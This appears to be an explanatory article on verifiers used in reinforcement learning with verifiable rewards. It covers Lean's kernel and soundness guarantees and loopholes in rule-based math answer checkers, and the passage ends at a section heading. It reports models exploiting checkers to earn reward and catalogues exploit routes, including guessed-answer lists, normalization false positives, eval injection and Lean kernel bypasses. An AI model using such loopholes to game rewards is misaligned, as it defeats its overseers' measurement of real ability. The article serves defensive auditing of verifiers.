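# Exploitable loopholes in nominally sound answer checkers and proof assistants

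## What answer checkers and proof assistants guarantee

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards from a program, called a verifier, that checks each output. The model attempts the same problem several times, the verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare a final answer with an answer key or check a formal proof.

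*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer, with a verification function. This function gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for any other.

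Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and describe the usual training step. The model samples G responses to a problem, the verifier gives each a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization computes an advantage for every response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If the verifier accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. The formula has no term for whether the accepted response was correct.

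Much therefore depends on the verifier, and developers have chosen rule-based ones because they trust them. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's developers avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks after observing reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Their earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), still gives the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR and lists the algebra package SymPy and the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle as verifiers for mathematics. It acknowledges that a solution can still pass verification without being correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that made a stronger claim, that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

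### Two verifiers at work

An answer checker is a rule-based program that extracts a final answer from a text and tests whether it equals a reference answer. Suppose a problem asks for the probability of at least two heads in three tosses of a fair coin, and the reference answer is 1/2. A model writes half a page of reasoning and ends with `\boxed{0.5}`. The checker does not examine the reasoning. It finds the box, strips the formatting and compares 0.5 with 1/2. It rejects the answer if it compares strings, but accepts it if it compares numbers or uses an algebra package.

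A proof assistant is software in which people (or models) write statements and proofs in a formal language and a program checks them. Lean is the one that most of the work on language models uses; Rocq, formerly called Coq, and Isabelle are others. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem ten_is_even :
    ∃ k : Nat, 2 * k = 10 := by
  exact ⟨5, rfl⟩
```

The part before `:=` states that some natural number k satisfies 2k = 10, and the part after it is the proof. The keyword `by` introduces tactics, which are commands that build parts of a proof automatically. The tactic `exact` supplies a finished proof, here the number 5 together with `rfl`, which stands for "both sides are equal by computation". Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. *Notes on Lean*, a University of Helsinki course text, gives an example in which `0 = 0` is a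 type and `rfl` is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the claimed type.

### From source text to reward

Lean parses each command in a file, elaborates it and passes the result to the kernel before moving on to the next, according to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the official Lean Language Reference.

Parsing turns characters into a syntax tree and checks only that the text is grammatical. Any command can define new notation, which changes the grammar from the next command on.

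The elaborator translates the syntax tree into explicit terms of Lean's core language. For the theorem above, it expands the ∃ notation, works out that `*` means multiplication of natural numbers, runs the tactic and produces roughly the term `Exists.intro 5 rfl`. The elaborator also catches ordinary mistakes. If someone writes 4 instead of 5, Lean reports an error and no finished proof reaches the kernel. Other people's code also runs at this stage. A file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can construct declarations themselves. User-written tactics are the most common example. Metaprograms can do almost anything a program can do, including reading and writing other files on the machine.

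The kernel is the small part of the system that checks finished proofs, and the soundness of the whole system depends on it. It receives a name, a type and a term. According to the handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel first checks that the name is new and that the stated type is a valid type with no free variables. It then infers the term's type and tests whether that type is definitionally equal to the stated one, which means that the two agree once the kernel has unfolded and computed as far as it needs to. For `ten_is_even`, the kernel must check that 2 · 5 computes to 10.

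The kernel does no searching and runs no tactics, and recursive functions are translated into primitive building blocks before they reach it. This keeps it small enough for outsiders to write their own, and versions exist in Rust and Lean as well as the original C++. Outsiders can do this because a proof term contains all the information the checker needs. The Lean Language Reference describes proof terms as "sufficient evidence of the truth of a theorem". Under this arrangement, which designers call the de Bruijn criterion, believing a result requires trusting only the small checker, however complicated the search for the proof was.

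After accepting a theorem, Lean adds it to its environment, the table of everything declared so far. Once the file is finished, Lean writes the additions to disk as an .olean file. Declarations normally enter the environment through the kernel, but a metaprogram can try to bypass it, and a debugging option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, turns the kernel's check off. A separate tool called lean4checker replays a stored file through the kernel to find entries that never passed the check. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, if someone exports a proof and rechecks it with a separate program, the user doesn't need to trust the tactics and metaprograms that produced it. Otherwise, the user is also trusting the parser, the elaborator and the rest of Lean.

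The last component is the harness, the software around the checker that submits the model's output and turns Lean's messages into a reward or a score. A simple harness pastes the model's proof under the theorem, runs Lean and gives a reward if there is no error message. The harness must separately check that the file still contains the theorem the model was supposed to prove, with the same definitions behind it, and that the model has not left a `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) or added an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof). Lean records a `sorry` internally as an axiom named `sorryAx`, and its logic has three standard axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (one may pick an element of any nonempty type) and `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in a quotient). The kernel will check a proof from any axioms, so the harness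 has to check which ones the proof used.

The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for an acceptance to mean what people take it to mean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems and draws the pipeline from problem to reported score with the kernel as its "trust boundary". Lean's guarantee covers only what happens at that boundary. The translation of the problem into Lean, which comes before it, and the harness and reported score, which come after, have to be validated by other means.

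The precautions a proof needs depend on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, whose authors want a valid proof but may make mistakes or run into bugs, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit a flaw. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This classification is about precautions and does not assume anything about what a model wants. Training that rewards acceptance favors whatever Lean and the harness accept, valid or not, and everyday Lean use, where a mathematician watches the screen, never tests them in this way.

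### What soundness means

Lean's logic is a type theory, a set of rules for deriving judgments of the form Γ ⊢ t : P, read as "from the axioms Γ, the term t has type P". A model of the logic assigns a set ⟦P⟧ to every type P, and a proposition P holds in the model when ⟦P⟧ is nonempty. The logic is sound if the following is true:

If the rules derive Γ ⊢ t : P, and the axioms in Γ hold in the model, then P holds in the model.

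A kernel is correct if it accepts t as a term of type P only when the rules derive that judgment. Because the logic is sound, if a correct kernel accepts a term of type P from the given axioms, P holds in the model of the logic. The proposition `False` corresponds to the empty set in that model, so a correct kernel will never accept a proof of it from the three standard axioms, whatever the input file contains.

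The guarantee needs a model, which Mario Carneiro constructed in his 2019 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Type Theory of Lean*. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro restates the result that Lean is consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, plus the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, for each natural number n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that no set-building operation reaches it from below, and ZFC alone cannot prove that any exist. The model uses them because Lean's types are arranged in an infinite sequence of universes, each a member of the next, and each universe needs a large enough set to represent it. A single proof uses only finitely many universes, so some finite n is enough for it. The consistency result could hardly avoid being relative, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength cannot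 prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Consistency and soundness are easy to confuse. In a 2023 thread on the Lean community's forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023), a user who had just been given Carneiro's result as an answer asked how the two were related. Consistency means that no proof of a contradiction exists, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", yet the new theory proves a false statement about numbers. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, use this example to show that Lean and set theory could be equally free of contradiction and still disagree about arithmetic.

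They then prove that the two systems agree on every sentence of second-order arithmetic, which quantifies over natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves such a sentence φ if and only if Lean's type theory has a term of the type that expresses φ in the usual way. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, stated as follows: for every a there is a b such that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 is a product of two numbers greater than 1. (This wording counts 0 and 1 as primes, which is harmless because the claim has to hold for arbitrarily large a.) They conclude that a mathematician who accepts the set theory and sees a Lean proof of this sentence should believe the conjecture. Second-order arithmetic cannot quantify over all functions from the reals to the reals, so the theorem does not cover the familiar competition problems that begin "find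 all functions f such that …". For those, one relies on Carneiro's model itself.

Between these theorems and a particular accepted proof stand several assumptions:

1. The set theory is consistent, and the person relying on the proof accepts it.

2. The theorem covers the logic that the current version of Lean implements. Carneiro wrote the 2019 proof for Lean 3. The kernel of Lean 4 added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and a few other features. Most of them amount to abbreviations, but nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures change the theory enough that the old proof no longer applies directly, though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. The thesis also has an error in a technical lemma behind the claim that a term has only one type up to definitional equality, which Carneiro now lists as a conjecture. Soundness does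 not depend on it, since another route to the model avoids the lemma. A proof that the type checker is correct does.

3. The kernel is correct. The theorem concerns rules on paper and the kernel is a program. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its whole release history, and then some crept in with Lean 4. Lean4Lean is Carneiro's attempt to close this gap with a second checker, written in Lean so that he can prove theorems about it. He has verified parts of it so far, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug in the kernel.

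4. The proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three. The soundness proof, as Carneiro (2025), in the conference abstract of *Lean4Lean*, points out, is about the theory with exactly those three added. A fourth axiom voids the guarantee unless someone justifies it separately.

5. The kernel really did check this term, on hardware and an operating system that worked.

6. P says what people think it says. A correct checker gives no protection against a file that redefines some deeply buried notion which no referee will look up, or that uses a Unicode lookalike to disguise a changed definition. Nor does it notice a misformalization, a formal statement that an honest translator simply got wrong.

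According to the Lean manual, two known oddities of Lean's type theory do not affect logical soundness: definitional equality is not always transitive, and a specially crafted term can send the type checker into an endless loop. If the checker hangs or gives up, it has not accepted the proof, so it has not certified anything false.

### The answer checker's weaker claim

No such theorem exists for answer checkers, and it is hard to see what one would look like. It would need a definition of "the final answer" in free text, which in practice is a set of conventions, such as taking the last boxed expression, stripping the units, and deciding whether a comma separates thousands or items in a list. Even then, the theorem could only guarantee agreement with the answer key, which someone typed in and may have got wrong.

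Answer checkers are trusted because of their conservative rules and measured precision. A checker rejects a response if it cannot establish that the answer equals the reference answer, so most of its mistakes should be rejections of correct answers, such as failing to match 0.5 with 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99 on mathematics, while the same checkers reject a noticeable fraction of correct answers.

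*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based checkers with language models acting as verifiers during training, using a stronger model, GPT-4o, to grade 1,000 sampled training problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from a specially trained model-based verifier diverged from GPT-4o's grades, a sign that the model in training had learned to fool the verifier. The reward from the rule-based checker did not diverge in this way. This is decent support for preferring rules to a neural judge, but much weaker support for the idea that the rules have no loopholes, because it shows only that the model did not exploit one in one training setup, over the length of the experiment.

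Answer checkers resemble the kernel more than they first appear to, since both reject whatever they cannot verify. The kernel's logic enforces this strictness, and loosening it means changing a theory that people have studied for years. An answer checker is only as strict as the person writing its rules, who is under constant pressure to relax them. When the checker rejects a correct answer such as 0.5, that answer gets no credit, and the obvious remedy is to add a rule that accepts answers the checker used to reject.

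### False positives, loopholes and grades of evidence

A false positive is a wrong answer or invalid proof that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the verifier as a noisy channel with a separate rate for each type of error. In Gupta and Joshi's notation, r* is the reward the designer intends, r̃ is the reward the verifier gives, and the false positive rate is P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0), the probability that the verifier rewards a response that should get no reward.

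Under that formula, whether a reward is deserved depends heavily on what the designer intended. A lucky guess that follows nonsensical reasoning deserves its reward if the designer wants correct final answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Similarly, Lean's kernel correctly accepts a valid proof of a misformalized problem, even though the proof doesn't deserve the reward.

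A loophole is a repeatable way to obtain a false positive. A wrong answer that matches a misprint in the answer key is a false positive but not a loophole, because it works on only that problem. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a loophole in a checker that accepts off-by-one answers whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. Their survey calls such errors systematic, and exploitable when the model can trigger them often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

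Evidence for loopholes comes in three grades, and they support different conclusions.

The strongest evidence comes from Gupta and Joshi, who describe models that were rewarded during training for exploiting a loophole in a benchmark of logic puzzles. The task was to find a general rule, but the deterministic checker tested only the labels the rule predicted. Models trained against it listed the labels without giving a rule, and from about step 250 the reward and the real performance diverged. The checker was neither a mathematical answer checker nor a proof assistant, but the case shows that a model can learn to exploit a checker that is entirely rule-based.

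People find other loopholes by inspecting ordinary model output that the harness has already counted as successful. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, relied on a bug that let Lean report success even though no theorem had passed the usual kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as a warning that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. They may well be right, but the published proofs show only that the model produced the trick unprompted. We would need the training records to tell whether training had rewarded it.

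The third grade consists of loopholes that people, or AI systems asked to look for them, built on purpose. The off-by-one rule belongs here because it was found during an audit that was searching for flaws. A constructed loophole proves that an exploit exists, but not how likely a model is to find it.

How much a constructed loophole matters depends on what the verifier was supposed to guarantee. A proof assistant's soundness is a claim about every possible input, so a single contrived proof of `False` from the standard axioms refutes it for that version of the kernel, even if no model has ever written such a proof. Nobody makes that claim for answer checkers, so a contrived false positive matters to the extent that a model in training is likely to trigger it.

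## How symbolic answer checkers accept wrong answers

Loopholes in answer checkers differ in how much of the problem a model must solve before it can exploit them. A tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 helps little unless the model has nearly solved the problem. If a checker accepts the question restated as the answer, a model can pass without solving any of it.

An answer checker works in up to four steps. It extracts the part of the response it identifies as the answer, normalizes that text (for example, by removing spaces and units), parses it into a mathematical object, and compares the object with the reference answer. Simpler checkers skip parsing and compare strings.

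Most of the examples here come from two programs. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* library performs all four steps, using SymPy for the last two. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains a string-based checker that NVIDIA adapted from a file in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library. The verl file grades answers to the DAPO-Math training collection.

The evidence for these loopholes is mostly of the weakest grade. It comes from source code, documentation, an issue tracker and one audit, and none of the works cited below reports a model that learned to use one of these loopholes during training. In Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes, the only false positives in rule-based mathematics checkers are ones that researchers injected on purpose.

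### Finding the answer

NVIDIA's checker keeps only the last 300 characters of a response. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, has 159 characters. The checker finds the last place in those 300 characters where the word "answer" is followed by a colon, and takes the rest of that line. An optional strict mode reads only the last 100 characters and takes the contents of the last `\boxed{…}`. Both modes ignore everything earlier in the response, even if the model argued there for a different answer.

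Other checkers grade the first answer in a response. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, part of the TorchRL library, takes the first pair of answer tags, so if a model guesses, reasons, and then corrects itself in a second pair, TorchRL grades the guess. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for people who write verifiers, recommends taking the last marker to avoid grading intermediate reasoning, although its own multiple-choice example takes the first. Either convention can reward an answer that the rest of the response contradicts. But neither helps a model that doesn't know the answer, because the checker still grades only one guess.

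Guessing works better if the checker collects several candidate answers from a response and accepts it when any of them matches. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for reasoning models, has answers that are integers from 0 to 999. A model that guesses one value at random is right with probability 1/1000, but if it lists k different random values, the checker accepts the response with probability k/1000. Listing ten values therefore succeeds 1% of the time, and listing all thousand always succeeds.

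Training makes this worse. With eight responses to a problem, each containing its own random list, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − k/1000)⁸

The chance that a group of eight responses earns at least one reward is 0.8% for single guesses, 7.7% for lists of ten and 57% for lists of a hundred. If only one list in the group passed, training would strongly reinforce it. A short window limits the number of guesses, but the last 300 characters still have room for about 70 three-digit numbers separated by commas, which would give a group of eight a 44% chance of a reward.

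NVIDIA's guide contains code that compares every reference with every prediction that Math-Verify extracted, and accepts the answer if any pair matches. This is harmless if the predictions are two representations of the same answer, but it is a loophole if they are separate answers from different parts of the response, because the model then gets extra guesses. The guide also tells developers to test each checker on responses with several final-answer markers, which would expose the problem.

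A milder version is in use. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) is a blog post by the developers of CRISP, a method that trains models to reason more briefly. Their scorer runs Math-Verify on the whole response and again on whatever follows "Answer:", and gives credit if either run succeeds. A response that boxes 204 and then writes "Answer: 512" can therefore get two guesses. The developers added the second run because their trained models often wrote an answer line with no box. The extra run recovered 129 of 4,000 responses for one model and 219 of 4,000 for another.

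They use this scorer to filter responses during training. CRISP trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been told to be concise, rather than rewarding correct answers directly. The post reports no hedging. Requiring the two runs to agree whenever both find an answer would close the loophole.

If the last box is empty or malformed, Math-Verify may grade an expression from the middle of the model's reasoning that the model never offered as its answer. This can happen because Math-Verify tries its search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general, gives priority to later matches, and returns the first match that it can convert into a SymPy expression. A checker in XTuner, another training library, has a "flexible" mode for grade-school word problems that takes the last number in the text as the answer. Its default mode requires a fixed marker before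 the number.

When a checker is used to compute rewards, Hugging Face recommends telling the model to box its answer, giving boxes the highest priority, and turning off the rules that repair malformed operators. These steps are meant to make the model write valid LaTeX, the typesetting language used for the answers. The strict mode of NVIDIA's checker rejects a box with unbalanced braces, and the extractor in NVIDIA's guide treats an empty box as no answer.

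### Deleting text that matters

NVIDIA's checker normalizes the reference answer and the model's answer in the same way, then accepts the model's answer if the two strings are identical. It keeps only the text after the last equals sign. It deletes spaces, the articles "a" and "an", and a list of words that includes "hours", "dollars" and "square". If an answer contains math between dollar signs, the checker keeps only the first such segment. It also unwraps several formatting commands and removes commas from strings that otherwise contain only digits.

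Each rule removes a real nuisance, but each can also make two different answers look the same. With these rules, all the wrong answers below pass:

| Reference answer | Wrong answer | What both become |
|---|---|---|
| `3 hours` | `3 minutes` | `3` |
| `0.\overline{3}` | `0.3` | `0.3` |
| `1, 2` | `12` | `12` |
| `2a + b` | `2 + b` | `2+b` |
| `square` | `\dots` | an empty string |
| `x^2 + y^2 - 4 = 0` | `0` | `0` |

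The bar in the second row marks a repeating decimal, so the reference is 1/3, but the checker accepts 3/10. In the fourth row, the rule that removes articles deletes a variable named a. In the fifth, the checker deletes the entire reference. It also deletes the LaTeX command for an ellipsis. The checker would reject "Square" with a capital S because the deletion rule is case-sensitive and does not remove that word.

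The unit rule can also reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, because it drops units before comparing. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives "180 minutes" for "3 hours" as an example of a correct answer that rule-based checkers may reject. NVIDIA's rules do reject it, since 180 is not 3, and they accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours". Math-Verify similarly reduces "10 cm" to 10, and Hugging Face's recommended settings for rewards leave unit handling on.

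Most of these errors require the model to have nearly the right answer, but the one in the last row can be exploited without solving any of the problem. If a dataset contains reference answers that are equations ending in "= 0", a model could answer 0 to all of those problems and be rewarded each time. It would have to learn which problems they are, but "find an equation of the plane" is a fairly clear hint. A dataset with only plain integers as reference answers would not have this loophole or most of the others in the table.

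How the checker reads an answer containing "or" depends on the answer's formatting. It reads `$5$ or $7$` as 5, because it keeps the first stretch of mathematics, but reads `x = 5 or x = 7` as 7, because it keeps what follows the last equals sign. A model therefore can't submit two guesses in either form. Listing AIME values doesn't work either, since the checker reads `1, 2, 3` as 123, which passes only when the correct answer is 123. But if the reference itself is `x = 5 or x = 7`, the checker reduces that to 7 too, and a model that found only the second root gets full reward.

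### Reading the notation

A parser can misinterpret notation. In January 2025, GitHub user xiaobanni (2025) posted 18 test pairs for Math-Verify in *Some wrong cases* and marked nine of the results as wrong. Math-Verify had rejected seven answers the user considered correct and accepted two wrong ones.

Much of the trouble one user had with Math-Verify came from missing dollar signs, which the library needs in order to recognize most LaTeX. After the user added them, one clear false positive remained. The reference answer was the mixed number 2½, written `2\frac{1}{2}`, and Math-Verify accepted 1 because it parsed the reference as 2 × ½. The maintainer confirmed the bug and later reported that mixed fractions worked. Without the dollar signs, the library had accepted 0.5 for the same reference, presumably because it parsed only the fraction and ignored the 2.

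Math-Verify may read only part of a LaTeX string that has no delimiters. PyTorch's checker takes the reference answer out of its LaTeX box before parsing it, which removes the delimiters that marked it as LaTeX. The code doesn't show how often this leads to a wrong verdict.

Sets and intervals are ambiguous even with perfect LaTeX. The expression (1, 2) can mean a point in the plane or an open interval, and a checker that accepts either reading will accept a point as the answer to a question about an interval. Math-Verify has separate rules for sets, intervals and comparisons between the two, and correctly accepts {1, 2, 3, 4} for {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4}. For finite sets, the safe rule is to require every element to match. If one matching element is enough, a set can be used to submit several guesses at once.

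The most serious parsing loophole gives the model control of the checker. Python's `eval` function runs a string as code, and SymPy's general string parser relies on it. If a checker passes the model's answer to `eval`, the answer can be a program. For example, it could create an object that compares as equal to everything, which would pass on every problem. It might also change the reward or read the reference answer from the computer's memory.

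NVIDIA's guide advises developers not to use `eval()` on model-generated answers and recommends restricted search patterns or a purpose-built parser instead. Math-Verify uses a parser that reads LaTeX with a formal grammar. PrairieLearn's *sympy utils*, from a system for grading coursework, does evaluate answer strings, but with a given set of names and separate switches for sets, complex numbers and trigonometric functions. *math grader*, from the pita library, also screens expressions before evaluating them. It looks for patterns that might make SymPy hang or fail, such as too many unknowns, so its stated aim is reliability rather than security. None of these sources describes a model that ran code through a mathematical answer.

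### Deciding that two answers are equal

Numerical comparison needs a tolerance, because 0.333333 should usually match 1/3. The off-by-one loophole that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from such a tolerance. An independent researcher, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four checkers and found it in one of them. That checker compares strings first, then numbers, and finally symbolic expressions. Its numerical test accepts an answer a for a reference r if

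|a − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ · |r|

Off-by-one answers start to pass when r reaches 10,000 because the right-hand side is then 1. In Xin's tests the checker rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to smaller references and accepted all 206 answers to references of 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate of 16% therefore depends only on the share of large references in the tests. For off-by-one answers, the rate would be 0% on AIME and 100% on problems about large counts. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

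The example in NVIDIA's guide uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so integers above about a million count as equal if they differ by one. It also uses an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so any two positive numbers smaller than a millionth count as equal. The guide warns against universal tolerances and tells developers to choose tolerances for each task.

A user, xiaobanni, complained that Math-Verify rejected 100/3 when the reference answer was 33.3. The library's maintainer considered a looser rule that would infer the required precision from the number of decimals, but noticed that rounding to the less precise number would make 0.1299 equal to 0.1. The maintainer decided against inferring precision at all because it could easily cause false positives.

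Symbolic comparison has a more valuable loophole, because the checker can do the calculation that the model was asked to do. A symbolic checker typically subtracts the reference answer from the model's answer, simplifies, and accepts if the result is zero. This lets it recognize that 2√2 equals √8. But if a problem asks for 17 · 23 and the model answers `17*23`, SymPy carries out the multiplication and finds a difference of zero. Math-Verify did a small calculation of this kind in the mixed-number bug, when it evaluated 2 × ½ as 1.

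Symbolic checkers are especially prone to accepting wrong answers when a problem asks for a change of form. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* lists x² − 2x + 1, where the reference answer is (x − 1)², among the correct answers that string comparison misses. But if the problem was to factor x² − 2x + 1, the model has only repeated the expression it was given. A symbolic checker would still accept the answer, because its comparison function receives the two expressions without the problem statement.

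The *math grader* code contains a partial fix. If only one of the reference and the model's answer is written as an integer, the code rejects the answer without calling SymPy, so it rejects `17*23` when the reference is 391. This covers AIME completely, since all its answers are integers, but gives no protection when the reference is a fraction, a root or a polynomial.

Hugging Face anticipated the same trick with inequalities. When a problem asks for the solution of an inequality and the reference is an interval, a model could copy the inequality from the question, and a checker that converts inequalities into intervals would solve it. Math-Verify therefore rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval, although it accepts an interval when the reference is an inequality. According to the documentation, a model could otherwise learn to output the inequality unsolved. The `allow_set_relation_comp`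 setting turns this protection off.

The protection works only if the reference answer is passed first, and the documentation's example includes the comment "Order here is important!" PyTorch's checker passes the model's answer first. Under the documented rules, this reverses the protection, so an inequality from the model can match an interval in the reference. How often this happens is unclear, because the checker also removes the box around the reference answer, and Math-Verify may then fail to recognize the interval. Swapping the two arguments would restore the intended behavior.

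A checker also needs a verdict when SymPy crashes or never finishes. If it counted these cases as passes, a model could earn rewards by writing expressions that crash or hang SymPy. No checker described here is known to pass such answers. TorchRL's checker catches the exception and compares strings instead. NVIDIA's guide recommends running the comparison in a process that the harness can stop, and recording a parser failure separately from a wrong answer. One of the environments the guide lists can fall back to a language model as judge, so an answer the rules can't handle may reach a grader that is easier to fool.

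### Why developers keep loosening the rules

Strict checkers discard a great deal of correct work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each problem in a dataset of more than 250,000. They kept the responses that contained a box but failed a widely used rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. Two language models then regraded them, and the researchers counted a response as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. By this measure 87,000 of the 226,000 rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. (The paper's abstract describes the figure as a share of the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones.)

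Checkers most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval for an inequality. These errors slow training, because when the checker rejects every response in a group, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that group. At one point early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language models. Xu and colleagues added a small language model to review the rejections, which raised pass rates by up to 10% across several benchmarks.

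Reported scores create the same pressure. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* graded the same MATH-500 responses from Qwen3-8B, an open model, in three ways. The DAPO rules gave 18.55%, mostly because the model boxed its answers and the rules looked for "Answer:". Also accepting boxed answers raised the score to 78.15%, and using Math-Verify raised it to 96.35%. The developers recommend Math-Verify as the default. They give convincing examples of correct answers that the stricter methods missed, but report no check for wrong answers among the newly accepted ones.

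Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that the old leaderboard failed to parse the response "So it's \frac{1}{9}", which had no box or answer marker. To grade such a response fairly, a checker has to search ordinary prose for anything that looks like an answer.

A checker that compares normalized strings accepts the answer a for the reference r if n(a) = n(r), where n(x) is the normalized version of a string x. If a developer adds another rule m at the end, the test becomes m(n(a)) = m(n(r)), and every pair that matched before still matches. The new rule can therefore add correct and wrong acceptances, but it can't remove an existing false positive. To remove one, the developer has to narrow an old rule or add a veto such as the integer rule in *math grader*. Either change may make the checker reject correct answers again.

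### Testing a checker by rewriting answers

Someone normally has to grade the answers a new rule accepts to find out whether the rule is safe. Metamorphic testing avoids this by changing a program's input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. Researchers usually apply it to models, but Xin applied it to the checkers.

If a rewrite T preserves the meaning of a reference answer g, for example by adding a period at the end, a correct checker must accept T(g) when the reference is g, so a rejection is a certified false negative. If T changes the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, a correct checker must reject T(g), so an acceptance is a certified false positive. Nobody has to judge individual answers, because the choice of rewrite determines the correct verdict. Every row of the table above is a certified false positive.

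Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Among rewrites that preserved the meaning and fell within each checker's stated scope, a string normalizer descended from DeepSeek-Math accepted 95.2%, the checker with the off-by-one loophole 87.3%, Math-Verify with LaTeX 79.9%, and Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions 53.8%. Trivial differences caused most of the rejections, with whitespace and punctuation accounting for 93% of those by Math-Verify with LaTeX.

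Xin also separated rejections from crashes. The checker with the off-by-one loophole failed on correct rewrites only when it crashed. The distinction matters for false positives too, because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have a perfect record if the audit counted crashes as rejections.

The ranking of the checkers depends partly on 2,000 synthetic reference answers, which Xin created because sets and intervals were rare in the existing datasets. Without these answers, the string normalizer drops to 87.8% and the checker with the off-by-one loophole rises to 88.3%, so the top two change places, although Xin reports that the order stays the same.

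The method also finds only the errors that its rewrites can trigger. Xin's tests mostly rewrite the answer alone, so they would not reveal a scorer that allows a long response two guesses. The main results report one mechanism for false positives, the off-by-one error, because the test set included a rewrite that adds 1 to a number. Someone would have to think of changing hours to minutes to find the unit error in NVIDIA's checker this way.

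## How training turns a rare checking error into a habit

Xin tested checkers on deliberately altered answers. Most published error rates come from a simpler test, in which researchers compare a checker's verdicts on a model's ordinary answers with those from more careful grading. Rule-based answer checkers do very well on this simpler test.

Cai and colleagues report verdicts on 500 answers to MATH-500 problems. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The judge accepted one answer in which the answering model had miscopied the problem and then written a long row of empty boxes.

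The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It solves about 52% of these problems, so about 240 of the 500 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 70% of those.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* covers more data. Its researchers drew 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and used GPT-4o to grade the models' responses. These are the results for responses from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts):

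| Dataset | Math-Verify precision | Math-Verify recall | verl checker recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.92 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.995 | 0.935 | 0.86 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.89 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.988 | 0.877 | 0.78 |

The verl checker's precision rounds to 1 on all four datasets. GPT-4o agreed closely but not perfectly with two human graders (F1 score 0.98), so a difference of a few thousandths could easily come from its own mistakes.

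Precision also depends on how often the model answers correctly. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a precision of 0.997 if the model is right 80% of the time, but 0.91 if the model is right 10% of the time. A false positive also does the most damage in training when it occurs on a problem that the model mostly fails.

### What zero errors in 500 can rule out

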